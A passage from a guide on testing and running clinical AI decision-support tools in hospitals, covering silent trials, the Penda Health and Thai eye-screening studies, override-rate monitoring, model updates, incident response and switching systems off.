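The model is less clear about who decides whether the system moves to live service. In one place, a department's assurance board decides. In another, the senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the service, decides after consulting the board. A hospital should settle this before it starts, because the board and the owner may disagree when a trial has gone badly and the launch date is close.

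### Silent running

Silent running, or shadow mode, can expose problems that do not show up in stored records. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts a kidney obstruction in infants. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than guessing. The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live patients.

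Results from running a system silently can also inform the assurance case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team ran chest X-ray software silently and used what it learned to choose the settings and prepare its DCB0160 safety case.

How long silent running should last depends on how common the condition is. If the ward system catches about 80% of patients who deteriorate, the hospital needs to observe about 62 such patients to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. With 1,000 patients a month, of whom 20 deteriorate, this takes about three months. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials but no formal guidelines for running them. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidelines, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according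 to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

Silent running can't test trust, training or the interface, because users don't see the alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. In early testing, acknowledging one red alert could make the software check the unfinished notes again and raise another, so clinicians could get stuck in a cycle of pop-ups. This would not have happened if the alerts had been hidden. The first design also showed nothing when all was well, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, and Penda added a green tick to show that there was no problem.

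People also enter different data once they can see the output. By the end of Penda's study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. The software therefore had more text to analyze in use than when it ran silently, and its accuracy may have differed too.

A hospital also has to decide what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger. At Penda, the software ran silently for some clinicians. It raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain, who died, but the clinician could not see the alerts. A hospital could ask a doctor outside the ward to check the most extreme scores, although acting on them would make the results harder to interpret.

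### The supervised trial

DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report about an AI system's first use in live care. This stage comes after silent running and before a large randomised trial, which has its own guideline, CONSORT-AI. DECIDE-AI's 17 AI-specific items cover who the users were, how they learned the system, how it fitted into their work, how often they agreed with it, and whether it was easy to use. Researchers should also report any changes to the system during the study and any errors, including malfunctions and users' mistakes.

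Many studies leave most of this out. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* checked six studies against DECIDE-AI and found that they reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 items. None reported whether any errors had occurred. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline with no pass mark, so a complete report can still describe a bad system. The hospital can use it as a checklist when planning its own trial, so that staff record what they will later need to report, such as how quickly nurses learned the system.

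#### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening project in Thailand is an early example of what can be learned from a supervised trial. The software screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and it was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. In principle it could give a result within ten minutes, whereas patients sometimes waited ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the software.

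Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images it rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. The software also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse complained of screening only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been queuing from 6 a.m.

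The software rejected blurred images by design, to protect its accuracy. A test that counts only accepted images would not show that these rejections forced patients to travel or miss work. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then changed the procedure. Eye specialists reviewed the unreadable images together with the patient's records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel.

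Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported more encouraging accuracy from a larger study that followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites and overlapped with the fieldwork. The software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. Regional specialists, who checked every image as a safeguard, caught 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. But the study excluded people whose eyes the nurses couldn't photograph. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists some of the expected advantages as open questions, such as whether patients are more likely to act on a referral they receive on the spot.

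Google later licensed the model to companies that planned to seek approval for it in Thailand and India. By then it had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. That suggests the early problems did not prevent wider use, but the count does not show how many images the software still rejects.

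### Limited release at Penda Health

Penda's clinics rely on clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship and treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints. The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for help.

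Penda's staff audited 100 randomly chosen cases from that version and found no unsafe advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from later in 2024 and found harmful advice in 7.8% of them. If that rate had applied to Penda's audit, the chance of finding no harmful advice would have been about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently, though the tool or its use may also have changed. Of the 115 pieces of harmful advice, 67 ended up in the clinicians' final notes. The tool also helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their own first notes in 118 visits.

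#### The 2025 study

The second version checks the notes in the background each time a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means optional advice is available. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but does not have to change anything.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits.

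| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March | 95% interval from 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 22–41% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 7–24% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 7–18% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors associated with the tool were not statistically significant. From March, the tool was associated with one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

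Penda had noticed during that month that clinicians were often ignoring sound advice. It tracked the share of visits in which the software's final rating of some part of the notes was red. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues, discussed cases in which someone had acted on a red alert, and told clinicians how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

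Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in the first month, they found that the software responded too slowly to be useful, and engineers cut the average delay to less than three seconds. Penda also revised the instructions for when an alert appeared. These changes came shortly before or during the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects from that of coaching. Coaching also seems to have failed with the clinicians who ignored the most alerts, whose rate got worse towards the end.

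Clinicians with the tool also started to make fewer mistakes before it responded. The share of their visits in which at least one first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% for clinicians without the tool. They may have been learning medicine, or learning to write notes that the software wouldn't flag.

The same ambiguity affects the main result, because the doctors on the panel judged written records and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some apparent improvements in care may therefore have been improvements in note-taking. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool uses, paid for the study, and its staff helped analyse the results.

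Visits with the tool were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which works out to roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time for each treatment error avoided. Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

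#### The randomised trial that followed

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or a missed diagnosis.

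Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis and treatment. But antibiotic prescribing for fever did not clearly improve, and neither did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Better notes are therefore weak evidence that patients recover faster, particularly in primary care, where most patients in both groups recovered without a treatment failure.

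The researchers added no incentives to use the tool. Reviewers considered its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of 1,000 red alerts, but clinicians fully followed it in only 20% and partly followed it in 57%. More coaching might have produced a measurable benefit, but nobody has tested this by randomly assigning clinicians to receive it. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI may already have learned from the tool.

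The trial's safety arrangements are worth copying at the ward hospital. An independent board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The board found no safety problem that required any of these steps. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but a trial of this size could still miss a rare harm.

### Monitoring a system in general use

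A hospital needs a record of a system's normal behaviour to notice when it changes. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) compares four frameworks that UK departments use: the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, the OECD's AI Principles, the EU AI Act and the UK's AI Playbook. All four contain plenty of guidance on checks before deployment, but three contain little on what Chakraborty calls "activation", the step of putting a system into live use and recording its normal behaviour. Chakraborty uses the comparison to support a new model that fills this gap, so it isn't a neutral survey, but the advice is practical. In the first weeks of general use, the hospital should record the system's usual figures, set limits for each, and name the person who will respond when a figure crosses its limit.

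Trouble usually shows up first in the share of outputs that staff open, which the hospital can break down using the funnel described earlier. The hospital should also track override rates and the correction rate in a sample of cases reviewed by an expert. Complaints and incidents are too rare for their totals to mean much. Penda recorded seven safety reports among clinicians with the tool and five among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but reading the reports revealed that some clinicians had missed or ignored useful alerts.

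Patient outcomes matter most, but they are hard to interpret because timely treatment can make correct alerts look false. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) suggest several ways to address this, such as comparing patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 30%, for example, patients with scores of 31% and 29% are almost equally ill, so if those at 31% do better, the alert is probably helping. This method needs many patients close to the threshold, and it reveals little about the sickest patients, whose scores are far above it.

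#### A week with too many overrides

Suppose the hospital also has software that recommends drug doses. It makes 500 recommendations a week, and doctors usually override 100. One week they override 125. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is

√(500 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 8.9,

so 125 is about 2.8 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a week like that about once every five years. If the hospital tracks ten independent measures this way, however, it can expect a false alarm about twice a year.

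The cases may well not be independent. One sceptical doctor may account for a dozen overrides, or one patient with an odd blood result may prompt several. If this doubled the variance, 125 would be only two standard deviations above the expected total, which is a reason to look at the records but not to switch off the software. The hospital can measure how much the weekly total varied over the first few months instead of guessing the variance.

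A bad week could mean that the software has got worse, the patients have changed, or doctors have lost trust in the software. In the example below, 50 of the usual 500 recommendations are wrong. Doctors override 80% of the wrong ones and 13% of the correct ones. One patient in five has kidney disease, which makes dosing harder, and doctors override half the recommendations for these patients.

| | Usual week | Software got worse | More kidney patients | Doctors lost trust |
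|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 88 | 67 | 50 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 40 | 70 | 53 | 40 |
| Correct ones overridden | 60 | 55 | 72 | 85 |
| Total overrides | 100 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 40% | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| Override rate within each patient group | Normal | Higher | Normal | Higher |

The hospital should begin with the last row, because it needs only existing records. If doctors are still overriding half the recommendations for kidney patients, but the share of kidney patients has risen from a fifth to a third, the change in caseload explains the increase in overrides. The software may still need attention, since it is now making more mistakes in total.

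If the rate has risen within each group, a pharmacist can work out the right dose in each of the 125 cases without seeing what the software or the doctor chose. At three minutes a case, this takes about six hours. If most of the overrides were right, the software has probably got worse. If far fewer than usual were right, doctors have probably lost trust in it. The pharmacist should also check some accepted recommendations, because the overrides don't include wrong doses that doctors accepted. A second reviewer would help with disputed cases. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted data from hospital records, which found that when the AI and people disagreed, the people were at fault nearly half the time.

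Real weekly data will be less clear than the table, and the causes can overlap, because doctors who see more errors will also start to doubt correct answers. A sudden fall to 75 overrides deserves the same investigation, because doctors may have stopped checking the system's answers.

### Updates that users don't expect

Users learn where a system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a more accurate model can make people and AI perform worse together if it makes errors where users don't expect them. Suppose the dosing software is wrong in ten cases out of 100, all of them kidney patients, and doctors who know this catch eight of the errors. The final dose is right in 98 cases. An update cuts the errors to six but spreads them among other patients, and doctors catch only one. The final dose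 is now right in 95 cases.

Before an update, the hospital should therefore compare the two versions' overall accuracy and also count the cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. It can find these cases by running the new version alongside the old one without showing staff the new version's output. CDDO suggests releasing new versions of some higher-risk systems to 5% of cases, then 25%, then all. In a hospital, switching one ward at a time would be less confusing than having a nurse work with two versions in the same shift.

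CDDO's "no silent updates" rule also requires a record of every change to a model. If the supplier made the change, the service should normally pause until someone has retested the model. Nurses may not read the change log, so the hospital also has to tell users what has changed and give an example of a case that the new version handles differently. The contract needs to require the supplier to notify the hospital of updates. Otherwise, the hospital may not learn of one until it notices a change in its override figures.

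### After an incident

Suppose the dosing software recommends ten times the right dose for a child, and a nurse catches the error before the dose is given. News will spread through the hospital within hours. If managers say only that they have "resolved the issue", staff cannot judge whether the software is safe for their own patients.

The hospital could start by telling staff which patients the fault affected, what caused it and how the supplier fixed it. If tests show that the fault never affected adults, their doctors could keep using the software while it returns to a supervised trial for children. Staff should see the results of those tests, including any failures. At Penda, clinical leaders helped persuade people by discussing cases in which a red alert had improved care. But a hospital that described only successes after a near miss would seem to be hiding something.

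The aim is calibrated trust, which may be lower than it was before the incident. In the example above, doctors normally override 13% of correct recommendations and 80% of wrong ones. If the incident raises the first figure to 19%, recovery means bringing it back down without reducing the second. If doctors also start accepting more wrong doses, they have been reassured too much.

### Withdrawal to fallback working

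Someone on duty has to be able to switch the system off at any hour. CDDO wants a named person to be able to pause, disable or roll back any AI component. In a hospital, this should be a role filled on every shift, such as the nurse in charge, because a named manager may be off duty. Staff should need less evidence to switch the ward system off than to switch it back on. However, a single false alert isn't a good enough reason to switch it off, because patients would lose any protection it was giving them.

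Staff need to know immediately that the system is off, or they may take the lack of alerts to mean that patients are well. A message should stay on every screen, and the nurse in charge should go through the alerts that were open when the system stopped. Scoring 28 patients on paper six times a day, at one minute per score, would add almost three hours to a ward's daily nursing work. The hospital can manage that for an afternoon, but a two-week shutdown would require more staff.

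Withdrawal can be partial. If an update caused the problem, going back to the previous version may be safer than switching to paper, since staff already know its faults. If the problem affects only one group of patients, the hospital can turn the system off for that group alone, provided the screen makes clear who is no longer covered. Before switching the system fully back on, the hospital should run it silently for long enough to check that readings are arriving again.

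There is little evidence on how well organisations do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reviewed the research on clinical AI in service and found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

Other hospitals using the same software may soon have the same accident. Chakraborty found that all four public-sector frameworks give too little detail on how organisations should learn from experience and share the lessons. The hospital could start by sending the supplier and its other customers a one-page account of each serious fault, covering which patients it affected, how staff noticed it and what they did next. It could then add the case to its own tests, so that the next version has to pass it before reaching a ward.
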